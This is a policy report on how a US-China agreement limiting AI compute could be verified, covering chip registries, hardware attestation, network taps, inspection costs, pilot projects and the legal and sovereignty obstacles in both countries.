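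A refusal is even weaker evidence if the host has no duty to allow the inspection. The INF Treaty's inspection rights expired in 2001. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, the 9M729, it gave Russia the names of companies involved and the coordinates of tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Russia replied that the missile's range was too short for the treaty to cover. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile at Heart of Nuclear* (2018) reports that Russia would not let the United States inspect the missile. The dispute over its range was still unresolved when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

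States could check each other using methods that require less permission from the state being checked. *The Aftermath* considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will soon be moving around each other's territory. One of its authors has co-written a proposal for "cooperative technical means", under which states would agree to use satellites to monitor each other's missiles and bombers. A similar agreement for AI could let states check the number and size of declared data centres, but not how they are used.

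Delay is a bigger problem for AI than it was for missiles. The Votkinsk railcar stood still for about nine days. By the draft treaty's figures, a site with 10,000 H100s could reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days at half their peak speed, or in about three days at a fifth of peak speed. A government could finish the forbidden work while diplomats were still discussing the inspection procedure. If the accuser first asked for an explanation under the draft's dispute rules, the host would have five days to give one.

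The remedy is to stop the work while the argument goes on. The draft treaty requires chips to be switched off if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about their use. Outsiders could partly check a shutdown at a declared site without going in, because a data centre that has shut down draws little power and gives off little heat. A host with an honest objection would then have a reason to settle it quickly, and a dishonest one would gain no computing time by stalling. The rule would have to apply automatically, because the draft lets the United States and China each veto the technical body's decisions, including an order to switch off their own chips. Even an automatic rule would not stop work at a site that nobody had found.

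## Can hardware report without going through a government?

Outsiders who lose access to a data centre can still photograph its cooling towers, but they cannot see what its chips are computing. A device inside the building could provide that information if its readings went straight to the verifying side and no official could change them on the way. Several designs would achieve this in theory, but all of them would still need the government to let outsiders install the device, check it and keep it connected.

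### What the devices measure

Some AI chips contain a secret key, a long number that should never leave the chip, and use it to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a message came from that chip and that nobody has altered it. Baker and colleagues describe how chips could sign certificates of their work, for instance that a particular model came from particular code and data. Secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might also stop the operator from deleting a certificate or never producing one. Because the verifying side would check the signatures itself, a ministry that handled the certificates on the way could delay them but not rewrite them without being detected.

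A location check uses the same kind of key. A server belonging to the verifying side sends the chip an unpredictable message, and the chip signs it and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply reaches a server in Singapore after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, as long as the key is still inside the chip. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem. They also see the method's imprecision as an advantage, because it could reveal which region a chip is in without revealing the building.

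Under a licensing scheme, a chip runs at full speed only while it holds a valid licence. Harack and colleagues suggest that each renewal require the chip to sign a fresh message, so that the operator cannot stockpile licences. A late request could prompt an inspection. Whoever issues the licences learns which chips are in use. The issuer could be the verifying side, or the inspected state with the verifying side watching every licence it grants.

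Network taps copy the data that passes along a cable. Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly, so the traffic can show whether they did the declared work. According to Baker and colleagues, taps between individual chips would capture the most data, but engineers would have to redesign proprietary connections to fit them. Taps between racks are easier to install but capture less. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cruder method that does not involve reading the data. Inspectors would limit how much data can leave a group of, say, 128 chips, so that the group could answer users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run.

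Power sensors measure the work from outside. A site with 10,000 busy H100s uses about 300 megawatt-hours a day, at roughly 1.25 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server. If the declared work should have used 270 megawatt-hours and the meter records 300, the operator has to explain the extra 30, which is enough to keep 1,000 chips busy all day. Detailed power readings can reveal the data a chip is processing, so the verifying side should receive only totals or the result of comparing the readings with the declared work. Baker and colleagues also propose that secure computers rerun random parts of the declared work to check whether it gives the claimed results.

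### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers, three technical and three based on people. They drew on 18 expert interviews and considered only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of the work | The verifying side may not trust the maker |
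| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar readings | Results are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, hacking | Other countries cannot easily check it |

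According to the paper, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. The paper also offers a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies. Yet it concludes that the three technical layers "will likely be circumventable" until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how reliable they would be against a determined state.

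The history of security chips supports their caution. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Chipmakers have reasons to put speed before security, and they usually cannot fix a flaw in the silicon after making the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and reaches a similar conclusion. The most feasible ones help with monitoring and administration, but those a treaty would need most, such as meters inside the chip and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development.

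The layers can protect one another. A state that wanted to tamper with its chips would need engineers to do it, and any of them might report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. This protection weakens as AI takes over more of the engineering, although people still build and maintain the data centres.

### Two data centres and a private test

Harack and colleagues set out the most complete scheme for using such evidence without exposing secrets. It needs two data centres, one that belongs to the inspected state and does ordinary AI work, and a neutral one, probably in a third country, where both sides run the checks.

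Suppose China has promised not to train models on certain data about biological weapons, and the United States wants to verify this at a data centre in China. Before the work starts, inspectors from both countries examine the machines and wiring at both sites. They make sure data can leave only through monitored connections, and they fit sensors that detect tampering but not what the chips compute.

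As China then trains its model, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, the training data and the finished model, and sends them to the United States. A commitment is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. It does not reveal the file, but even a small change to the file would produce a different string, so China could not later pass off an altered file as the original.

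Next, China encrypts the files and sends them to the neutral site. Computers there recalculate the strings and compare them with the ones the United States already holds. If China had substituted a cleaned-up set of training data, the strings would not match.

The United States supplies the test, in this case a program that searches the data for forbidden material. Chinese experts can review the program before it runs to make sure it will not copy anything else. The United States can keep some of the test's contents secret so China cannot prepare for them, and China can have software check the hidden part for attempts to steal data. Both governments see the result, and the neutral site deletes the files.

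An optional lock would make the check harder to avoid. The finished model would leave the training site encrypted with two keys, one from each government, and the United States would hand over its key only after the model had passed. China would have a strong reason to settle any doubts, since it would have paid for a model it could not use.

The commitments could come from confidential computing, a feature of recent Nvidia chips that hides code and data even from the computer's owner, or from networking equipment outside the chips. Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not design the version of confidential computing in its Hopper chips, which include the H100, to resist sophisticated physical attacks. A site could use both sources so that a flaw in one would not ruin the evidence.

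This scheme does not rest on national accounting as defined here, because its conclusion would hold even if every Chinese regulator were lying. But the conclusion covers only the data centre that inspectors have examined, and only rules that software can test. AI systems that use the internet as they work may be impossible to verify this way, because their work involves sending and receiving outside data. For disputes that software cannot settle, Harack and colleagues suggest human assessors who would see the secret material and then live apart from most of society for a time.

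The neutral site is the weakest part. It would receive the most valuable files of two rivals, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that some of its security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call developing it, or discovering that it cannot work, "a major crux" for AI verification. The host country could also seize the building, so each government might keep the right to destroy everything in the computers' memory. Several sites in different countries would make the parties less dependent on any one host.

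### Checking without a chip that both sides trust

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working draft, proposes a design that needs neither a neutral country nor a chip that both rivals trust. It assumes that each government is colluding with its own companies. The design relies on shared parts that are simple enough to inspect, such as the passive fibre splitter, which fuses strands of glass so that light in one also enters another. A splitter contains no electronics, so an inspector with a microscope can see whether someone has altered it.

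The verifying side supplies taps for the cables that connect a group of chips to the outside world. Each tap turns the traffic into hashes, which are short strings like those used as commitments. A splitter sends the same stream of hashes to both governments. The host recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap is sending nothing else.

Later, the verifying side picks some hashes at random. The host must put the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre. At least three separate computers there repeat the original calculation, one trusted by the host, one by the verifying side and one by a third party. The result leaves the room only if all the computers agree, and by default it contains little more than the hashes that passed.

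A host would probably prefer this to sending its secrets abroad. But the verifying side would need a sealed room of foreign computers in every data centre, and Cankaya acknowledges that more rooms mean more places where secrets could leak. A room shared by several data centres would be easier to guard, but they would have to send their data to it.

Random sampling keeps the checking manageable, as it does for inspectors checking a registry. After 10,000 checks with no failures, the verifying side could be 95 per cent confident that no more than 0.03 per cent of the computing work broke the rules. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day, so 0.03 per cent would be about 5 million requests a day. That may be tolerable if the agreement limits large research projects, but it is far too many if a single answer, such as instructions for a weapon, would be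 a violation.

Cankaya argues that the checks need not be perfect, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid every one of them. Such a state should hold back if

chance of detection × cost of discovery > expected gain

Faulty equipment and misjudgements by the software will also set off alarms, but the argument assumes that an alarm means cheating. If the system ran 10,000 checks a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce about one false alarm a day. The verifying side might soon stop taking alarms seriously. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for false alarms beforehand and agree how to investigate each one. A reader of the draft objects that no procedure can identify the cheats if the detector is too unreliable. The objection is strongest for rules that call for judgement, such as a ban on using AI for covert influence campaigns. Checking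 whether a model is on an approved list is much more clear-cut.

The method also needs the repeated calculation to match the original exactly. AI chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya has reproduced the output of Qwen3 4B, a small open model, exactly by recording details such as the software version and how many requests the chips processed together. Training is harder to repeat, and the draft's taps would need either a larger perimeter or access to much faster connections. Cankaya suggests verifying the use of finished models first and relying on later audits of new ones. This leaves out much of what the proposed agreements would need to check, since most of them restrict training. The method could still help at a site whose operator has promised to run only existing models.

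*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Cankaya co-wrote, specifies the tap in more detail. The device would make it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out unnoticed, though it would not directly stop the computation. This may still be enough, because a secret model is of little use if nobody can take it or its answers out of the building.

### Prototypes and pilots

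Parts of these systems already exist. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange's operator uses 60 networking devices to copy and time-stamp its traffic for regulators. Nuclear researchers have built instruments that measure a warhead's radiation and show inspectors only whether the warhead passes, which keeps its design secret. The harder task is to combine such parts into a system that survives an attack by a capable state.

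Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes one attempt. The startup is fitting a verification system to two servers, which have 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute. The servers will continue to do real work. The system is meant to show where the chips are, how the operator uses them and which model they have loaded. The institute decides how to attack the system, and Lucid Computing does not see the plan in advance. The two have agreed to publish the results even if the system fails. The project is due to last 18 months.

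One target of Lucid Computing's system is to estimate computing work from power use with an error of no more than 10 per cent. That would be useful for two servers, but at a large site it could leave a lot of computing undetected. If the estimates for 100,000 H100s were all 10 per cent too low, they would miss the work of 10,000 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month at a fifth of their peak speed for eight-bit arithmetic. The company describes the system as "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and calls the step from two servers to a hundred thousand chips unsolved.

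In a second pilot, the hardware engineering firm Amodo is testing network taps and repeated calculation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes the pilot but gives no results. Amodo also tracks progress across the field. According to Lucid Computing, Amodo's review found significant progress on the algorithms but rated several other tasks "not on track", including physical security, audits, and ways to confirm that a tap is installed correctly. Attack tests on repeated calculation had not started. Most of the lagging tasks involve people working inside a data centre, where the host government has the most control.

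### What a government can still do

Devices can report only on the chips they monitor, so a state could comply perfectly at its declared sites while using undeclared chips elsewhere. Cankaya leaves hidden sites out of the design and expects the solution to be more political than technical.

Even at a declared site, someone has to confirm that the devices are present and intact. A signature proves which key produced it, but not that every cable in the building passes through a tap. Harack and colleagues expect inspectors to work intensively at the start, then return for random checks and equipment changes. A site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, more than one a day, at the annual rate of 0.45 per cent recorded at one American supercomputing centre. Inspectors would have to live nearby, or the parties would have to accept repairs that nobody from the other side had watched.

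The parties also have to trust the manufacturers. A Chinese official may suspect that Nvidia's chips contain a hidden function that the American government could use, and an American official may suspect that Huawei's chips contain one for the Chinese government. Neither can settle this by examining a finished chip. Harack and colleagues explain that the methods that might reveal an advanced chip's full structure would destroy it. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

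Monitoring devices outside the AI chip avoid part of this problem. They can be much simpler than the chip, and the parties can attach them to old or untrusted chips, at a cost. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same open design, watch the devices being made, and take apart a random sample. Harack and colleagues add that the parties could build the devices together in older factories, since a sensor does not need the most advanced manufacturing. The parties could also pay outsiders to find flaws, they suggest.

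Joint vetting is better at detecting widespread tampering than a single altered device. Taking 300 sensors apart would very probably expose tampering with 1 per cent of a large batch, but if someone had altered only one in 10,000, the chance of finding it would be 3 per cent. A single sensor that could spy might be enough to steal a secret, even though a single faulty one would hardly affect an estimate of a site's computing. The host therefore needs protection besides vetting, and Cankaya's splitters provide some by letting the host see everything the foreign device sends.

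A government can also order companies on its territory to stop cooperating. It can disconnect the taps, refuse to admit technicians or take over the building, and cryptography can't prevent this. The American government could give Nvidia the same order, so China would have to consider whether a system that relied on Nvidia's keys or software updates would keep working in a crisis.

The usual reply is that a break in reporting would raise an alarm. Harack and colleagues describe chips that respond to coded signals every few seconds. They also propose putting small military data centres in sealed shipping containers, which the host could move to secret locations after a joint inspection. If a container lost contact for longer than an agreed time, the host would have to bring it back for another inspection. In Cankaya's design, the verifying side would notice at once if the hashes stopped arriving.

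Individual chips will often lose contact for innocent reasons. If each of 100,000 chips did so once a year, about 270 would lose contact every day. Losing contact with a whole site, or with its taps and power meters together, is therefore much more reason for concern than losing contact with one chip. If the agreed time limit for restoring contact were a few minutes, every network fault would become a diplomatic incident, but three days would be long enough for 10,000 H100s to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

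A cut connection is visible, like a refused inspection, which gives the hardware an advantage over a national registry. The hardware makes it much harder for a state to report falsely without anyone noticing, though it cannot make the state keep reporting.

### Who could switch the chips off?

Some of these mechanisms can also enforce an agreement. If the United States issued the licences for chips in China, it could slow or stop the chips by refusing to renew their licences, whether over a treaty violation or an unrelated dispute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates remote disabling as speculative because of its politics.

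Harack and colleagues consider a mutual version, in which each government could disable the other's chips, and compare it to nuclear deterrence. But American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so the United States would be putting far more at risk than China.

Another option is to divide the power to issue licences among several parties. Suppose five parties each hold a key, and each has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to respond when a licence falls due. If all five must approve, the licence would go through only 77 per cent of the time, and any one party could block it. If any three are enough, it would go through 99.9 per cent of the time, but three parties could approve a licence over the objections of the other two. If the United States and China held one key each, both would want to know who held the other three.

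Baker and colleagues warn that even verification without an off switch could concentrate information and power. In Cankaya's design, operators would have to keep the traffic from which the hashes were computed, including users' conversations, for as long as the agreement required. A government could be tempted to search those records for its own purposes. Baker and colleagues recommend limiting verification to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

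They also describe a milder form of licensing, in which the inspected state issues its own licences from a few known chips that the verifying side monitors. The verifying side could see how many licences the state had issued but could not refuse any, so the state could leave the agreement with all its chips still working. That would make the arrangement easier to accept, but the state would also lose less by leaving.

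## What would each arrangement cost, and how soon could it work?

The IAEA's accounts are the best available guide to what verification costs. For 2026, its member states approved €171.4 million for nuclear verification, or 39 per cent of the agency's operating budget, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). The agency listed another €40.2 million of verification work that it could do only with voluntary contributions. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field checks in 2025, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals.

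In 2023, the IAEA had 848 safeguards staff and €190 million, including €28 million in voluntary contributions, to cover 1,367 nuclear facilities and other locations. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days in the field, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Each of those days cost about €13,600, including the laboratories, analysts and managers who support the inspectors. The IAEA puts its core group at just over 275 inspectors, so they spent an average of about 51 days each in the field. The agency's count of field days includes travel and rest, according to *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020).

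These averages probably understate the cost of checking the United States and China. The IAEA inspects only selected plants in the five nuclear-weapon states, and for 2026 it budgeted about €1.5 million for verification in those states, less than 1 per cent of the total. It budgeted €12.8 million for Iran, which has a much smaller nuclear industry but attracts far more suspicion. An AI agreement would have to deal with similar suspicion in the two countries with the largest AI industries.

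### What national accounts save

If the IAEA kept the books itself, with one full-time bookkeeper at each of the 1,367 locations, its safeguards staff would grow from 848 to 2,215. At the 2023 average of €224,000 per employee, this would add about €306 million a year to its costs. The figure shows only the scale of what the IAEA saves by relying on national accounting, because one bookkeeper would be too many for a laboratory with a few grams of uranium and too few for a large fuel plant. By comparison, the IAEA budgeted €2.9 million in 2026 for processing and analysing what states declare. It acknowledges in *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) that its effectiveness and efficiency depend "to a large extent" on national and regional accounting systems.

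Governments and plant operators pay for those systems, so national accounts shift some of the cost instead of removing it. A chip registry would do the same, but the extra cost might be small because a company that has spent billions on chips presumably already keeps an inventory. Poorer countries may need help. In its 2026 budget, the IAEA had less than €1 million in assured funding for training national authorities and needed another €3.6 million from donors.

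IAEA members share the regular budget on a scale based on the UN's, according to *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (VCDNP, 2023), a guide from a Vienna research centre. Voluntary contributions are less evenly spread, and the United States provided 68 per cent of them in 2019. Compulsory contributions can arrive late. The EU has complained that members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's assessment. *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured* (Di Sario, 2026) cites staff who said inflation was eroding their flat budget. If the United States and China paid for most of an AI agency, either could weaken it by paying late. The parties could reduce this risk by depositing several years' funding in advance.

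### An illustration with 500 data centres

Suppose an agreement covers 500 large data centres. One estimate puts the number of sites above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. Suppose also that each employee costs $250,000 a year, close to the IAEA's average of about $242,000 at 2023 exchange rates.

If ten people lived near each site and monitored it all year, the bill would be

500 × 10 × $250,000 = $1.25 billion a year

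Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so a team of ten would have two on duty at any time.

Regular visits would need fewer people. Four visits a year, each taking 20 inspector-days, would require

500 × 4 × 20 = 40,000 inspector-days

If each inspector spent 100 days a year in the field, 400 inspectors could do the work for $100 million. But IAEA inspectors average about half that, and the agency has about three safeguards employees for every inspector. At the IAEA's full cost of roughly $14,700 per field day, the visits would cost about $590 million.

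A registry with spot checks would be cheaper still. One visit a year of five inspector-days per site would take 2,500 inspector-days.

| Arrangement | Inspectors' pay only | With IAEA levels of fieldwork and support |
|---|---|---|
| Registry with spot checks | $6 million | $37 million |
| Four visits a year | $100 million | $590 million |
| Resident teams of ten | $1.25 billion | $3.7 billion |

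The registry row leaves out what governments and companies would spend on the registry itself. The last figure for resident teams is probably too high, because these teams would travel less than IAEA inspectors do.

Even the expensive options are affordable for large data centres. The draft treaty discussed earlier put the price of 16 H100-equivalents at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. At that price, the chips in one data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents would cost $3.1 billion, not counting the building and its power supply. Visiting all 500 sites for a year would cost about a fifth as much as those chips.

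A resident team's annual cost of $2.5 million would be less than 0.1 per cent of the value of 100,000 chips, but five times the value of a small cluster of 16. An agreement covering such clusters would have to move them into larger sites, as the draft treaty proposes, or rely on national registries to track them.

The cheaper options also provide less evidence. Quarterly visits could confirm that chips were still in place, but between visits 10,000 H100s running at a fifth of their peak speed for eight-bit arithmetic could perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Resident inspectors would be more likely to notice new cables or missing racks, but without monitoring devices they could not see what the chips were computing.

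### The price of monitoring hardware

Hardware costs are harder to estimate because much of the equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace chips with inadequate security, although network taps and sensors could be fitted to some existing machines. Replacing all 20.2 million frontier AI chips at $31,000 each would cost about $630 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, since older chips are worth less and their owners will eventually replace them anyway.

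States could avoid most of that expense by requiring secure chips only in new purchases. If chips stayed in use for five years, replacing all the insecure ones would take five years from the start of the rule. Retrofitted devices could cover the insecure chips until then, if rivals trusted the devices.

Lost performance could cost more than the inspectors. A feature that slowed every frontier chip by 1 per cent would waste computing capacity worth about $6.3 billion at the same price. Spread over five years, that is about $1.3 billion a year, roughly the salary bill for resident teams at 500 sites. A device that added 1 per cent to the price of each chip would cost the same. Devices that only copy traffic need not slow the chips, and repeating a small random sample of the work takes little computing.

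Devices also wear out. In mid-2025, the IAEA had about 55,600 pieces of safeguards equipment and other registered items, which had cost it more than €259 million. It expected that from the late 2020s, replacing its equipment would cost more than members had usually given for this.

Planning for monitoring before data centres are built would help. World Nuclear News' *Viewpoint* argues that designing nuclear plants for safeguards from the start reduces the risk of an expensive retrofit. New data centres could likewise leave space for taps, meters and a sealed room, even if governments had not yet agreed what to put there.

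### How long before it works?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that physical inspections could start immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of research and development. They were most optimistic about one kind of secure processor, which engineers could probably design and test in under two years and then attach to existing chips.

Two years have now passed. The pilots described earlier are testing parts of such systems, one of them on just 16 H100s, and nobody has shown that the equipment would withstand a determined government. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work still said that remote location checks needed better protection against tampering. The missed date does not prove their estimate wrong, because they estimated how long development could take, not whether anyone would fund it. But it does mean states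 should not count on having the devices two years after signing an agreement unless serious development has already begun.

Earlier agreements show how quickly inspectors can start.

| Agreement | Signed or concluded | Inspections or monitoring began | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months |
| New START | April 2010 | April 2011 | 12 months |
| Iran nuclear deal | July 2015 | January 2016 | 6 months |
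| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |

The Iran deal had a head start because IAEA inspectors were already working in the country. The chemical convention took longest, mainly because 65 countries had to ratify it. An agreement between the United States and China would look more like the INF Treaty. The American government set up a new inspection agency for that treaty in January 1988 and had teams at Soviet bases by July. These intervals leave out the negotiations, which had gone on intermittently for six years in the case of the INF Treaty.

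Even if the technology for inspections is available immediately, staffing could slow an AI agency down. The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors lasts six months, and recent classes have had 11 people. At two such classes a year, training 400 inspectors would take about 18 years. A new agency would need larger classes, and it could also recruit engineers who already know data centres.

Inspections can also begin before the equipment is ready. The American inspectors at Votkinsk worked for about 20 months before their X-ray scanner was ready. AI inspectors could likewise start by counting chips and checking cables, then install devices later, as long as the agreement already gave them the right to do so.

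### Should registries come first?

Scher and Thiergart thought a chip registry could be ready in less than a year, which is about as long as it took to get inspectors into Soviet bases after the INF Treaty was signed. A registry's main advantage is that a government can create it without a rival's agreement. If negotiations then took six years, as they did for the INF Treaty, the registry could have several years of records by the time inspectors arrived.

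The objection is that governments may treat an early registry as proof of compliance, or keep its weak rules long after their weaknesses are known. Both happened with the small quantities protocol, a simplified nuclear agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1974 for countries with little or no nuclear material. Under the original text, such a country did not have to send an initial report of its material, and the agency could not carry out most inspections. A country could also keep the protocol while building a nuclear plant.

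The IAEA's Board corrected these faults in 2005, after 31 years, but each country had to accept the new text. Saudi Arabia gave up its old protocol only in the year to June 2025. At the end of that period, 13 countries still had the original version.

For years after the correction, the IAEA kept concluding that declared material in these countries remained in peaceful use, although it had neither an initial report nor a normal right to inspect. It has since stopped, which probably explains most of the fall in the number of countries for which it drew a conclusion, from 189 for 2023 to 175 for 2024. The 2024 figure comes from the IAEA's annual report.

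The harm may have been small, since most of these countries have hardly any nuclear material. A weak AI registry would matter more if it covered the countries with the most chips. Its rules would also go out of date faster. Suppose it recorded only sites with at least 10,000 chips, because a dangerous model required that many. If the requirement halved every year, about 300 chips would be enough after five years, and the registry would miss a site of that size.

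States could write protections against this into the registry's rules from the start. The minimum size at which companies must report a site could fall each year unless the parties agreed to stop it. Until outsiders had the right to visit unlisted buildings, the rules could allow them to report only that they had found the listed chips, not that the state was complying. The parties could also set the arrangement to expire, perhaps after two years, unless inspections had begun. However, a government that disliked inspections could wait for the expiry date, after which companies would still have their records but outsiders would lose the right to check them.

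## What would the United States and China accept?

A government that dislikes inspections can let a temporary registry expire or refuse to sign any agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that legal, commercial and sovereignty objections may stop an agreement before technical problems do. The sovereignty objections include several separate complaints, and earlier treaties dealt with some much better than others.

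### What the two states have accepted before

Modeling AI verification on nuclear safeguards would demand more of the United States and China than those safeguards ever have. As nuclear-weapon states, they accept IAEA inspections voluntarily. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear plants to the agency, because West Germany, Japan and others complained that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage. Under the resulting agreement, in force since 1980, the United States gives the IAEA a list of plants that excludes any with direct significance for national security, and the agency chooses which to inspect. China's agreement, in force since 1989, covers only the civilian plants that its government chooses to list.

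*Local detours on a narrow path* suggests that IAEA inspections in China could be a precedent for AI, since the inspectors work alongside the China Atomic Energy Authority and the nuclear safety regulator. These inspections show that foreign inspectors and Chinese officials can cooperate. But neither China nor the United States has to declare all its nuclear material, so inspectors can check whether a few declarations are correct, not whether they are complete. Both countries may also legally have nuclear weapons. An AI agreement, by contrast, would limit the United States and China themselves, and a secret site would violate it.

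The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent. Both countries joined in April 1997 and accepted the same duties as every other member, including declaring all their chemical weapons and admitting international inspectors. Those inspectors watched the United States destroy its stockpile, which it finished doing in July 2023, and have carried out hundreds of inspections in China. So neither government rejects complete declarations or foreign inspectors on principle. But chemical weapons were losing their military value by the 1990s, whereas both governments expect AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces.

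States accept less intrusion when they value what they would be giving up. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted about seven on-site inspections a year. The Soviets offered two or three. As War on the Rocks recounts, the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive verification. An AI agreement could similarly limit the size of data centres, which satellites can estimate, but not what the chips inside them do.

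### Secrets and military sites

Each arrangement would expose different secrets. A registry would show a rival how many chips a country has and where they are. American companies already publish some of this information. A complete Chinese registry, however, would have to include chips smuggled in despite American export controls. China would break the agreement from the first day if it omitted these chips, but declaring them would give American prosecutors leads. The two governments would probably need an amnesty for chips that China declared on joining, and Congress might resist one.

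A list of data centres would also help anyone planning to attack them. This objection did not prevent the INF Treaty, whose lists gave the coordinates of missile bases.

Human inspectors would learn less about AI work than a host might fear. Oxford Martin AIGI, a research group at Oxford University, notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. The inspector could still see how a company had arranged its cooling and networking equipment, but managed access would hide most of this if inspectors only had to count chips.

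AI companies have a particular reason to worry about theft. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of taking the output of leading American models, a practice known as distillation. China called the accusation groundless. An American company that believes the accusation will not want Chinese engineers near its servers, whether or not it is true.

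Military sites are harder still. Agreements usually handle them with a national-security exclusion. For example, the US Additional Protocol with the IAEA, in force since 2009, lets the United States exclude places and information connected with activities of direct national-security significance. This does little harm to the IAEA's work, because the United States is allowed to have nuclear weapons anyway. But in an AI agreement, the same exclusion would cover the projects that a rival feared most.

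The parties could limit the damage by capping how much computing capacity each may exclude. Suppose the United States has 14 million H100-equivalents and China has 2 million, and each may exclude 2 per cent. At a fifth of peak speed for eight-bit arithmetic, the 280,000 American units could reach a training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in just over three months, while the 40,000 Chinese units would need two years. A fixed cap of 10,000 units each would treat the parties equally and raise the time to about eight years. If the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP, however, 10,000 units could reach it in a month. An exclusion for military sites is therefore compatible with a loose training limit but not with a strict one, unless the parties also monitor the excluded sites in some less intrusive way.

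### Domestic law

American law protects companies from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that government safety inspectors need a warrant to enter a business whose owner objects. The warrant is fairly easy to get, because the government only has to show that it chose the site under reasonable, neutral rules. Congress followed this approach in 1998 when it wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, so officials ask a judge for a warrant if a company refuses entry. An AI agreement could do the same, particularly if inspectors drew sites at random from a registry.

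Two other parts of the 1998 law would cause more trouble if Congress repeated them for AI. One lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives its members no such right. The other forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. A similar rule for data would block the scheme of Harack and colleagues, in which each state sends encrypted files to a neutral data centre.

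An agreement might also be short-lived. A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make a political agreement without that vote, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but a later president can drop it. Donald Trump left the Iran deal in 2018 while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object to revealing where their chips are in return for a promise that the next American president might abandon.

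China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids companies to give data stored in the country to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A 2023 revision of the counter-espionage law extended that law to all documents and data bearing on national security. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a hidden data centre could face prosecution. The government itself can still cooperate under these laws, by giving approval or by signing a treaty that provides for the exchange of data.

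One dispute shows how this can work. For more than a decade, China cited secrecy rules in refusing to let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American regulator, inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to remove those companies from American stock exchanges. China gave way in August 2022. More than 30 American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they could choose which audits to examine and read the complete files. They could view some sensitive items but not copy them. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they examined.

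The case is encouraging because the inspectors had real access and used it. But they read company accounts in Hong Kong rather than entering a data centre on the mainland, and China agreed only when about 200 companies stood to lose their American listings. The United States has no similar threat to make over AI because it already restricts the sale of its best chips to China, though it could offer to relax those restrictions.

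### Unequal burdens

China has long refused to join American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons, arguing that its own arsenal is much smaller, and it could make the same argument about AI. According to Lim and Kok, Beijing says it cares about AI safety but objects to measures that would stop it from catching up. In the example above, if both countries froze their stocks, the United States would keep seven times as much computing power as China. If both had to come down to a common ceiling, American companies would have to switch off most of their chips.

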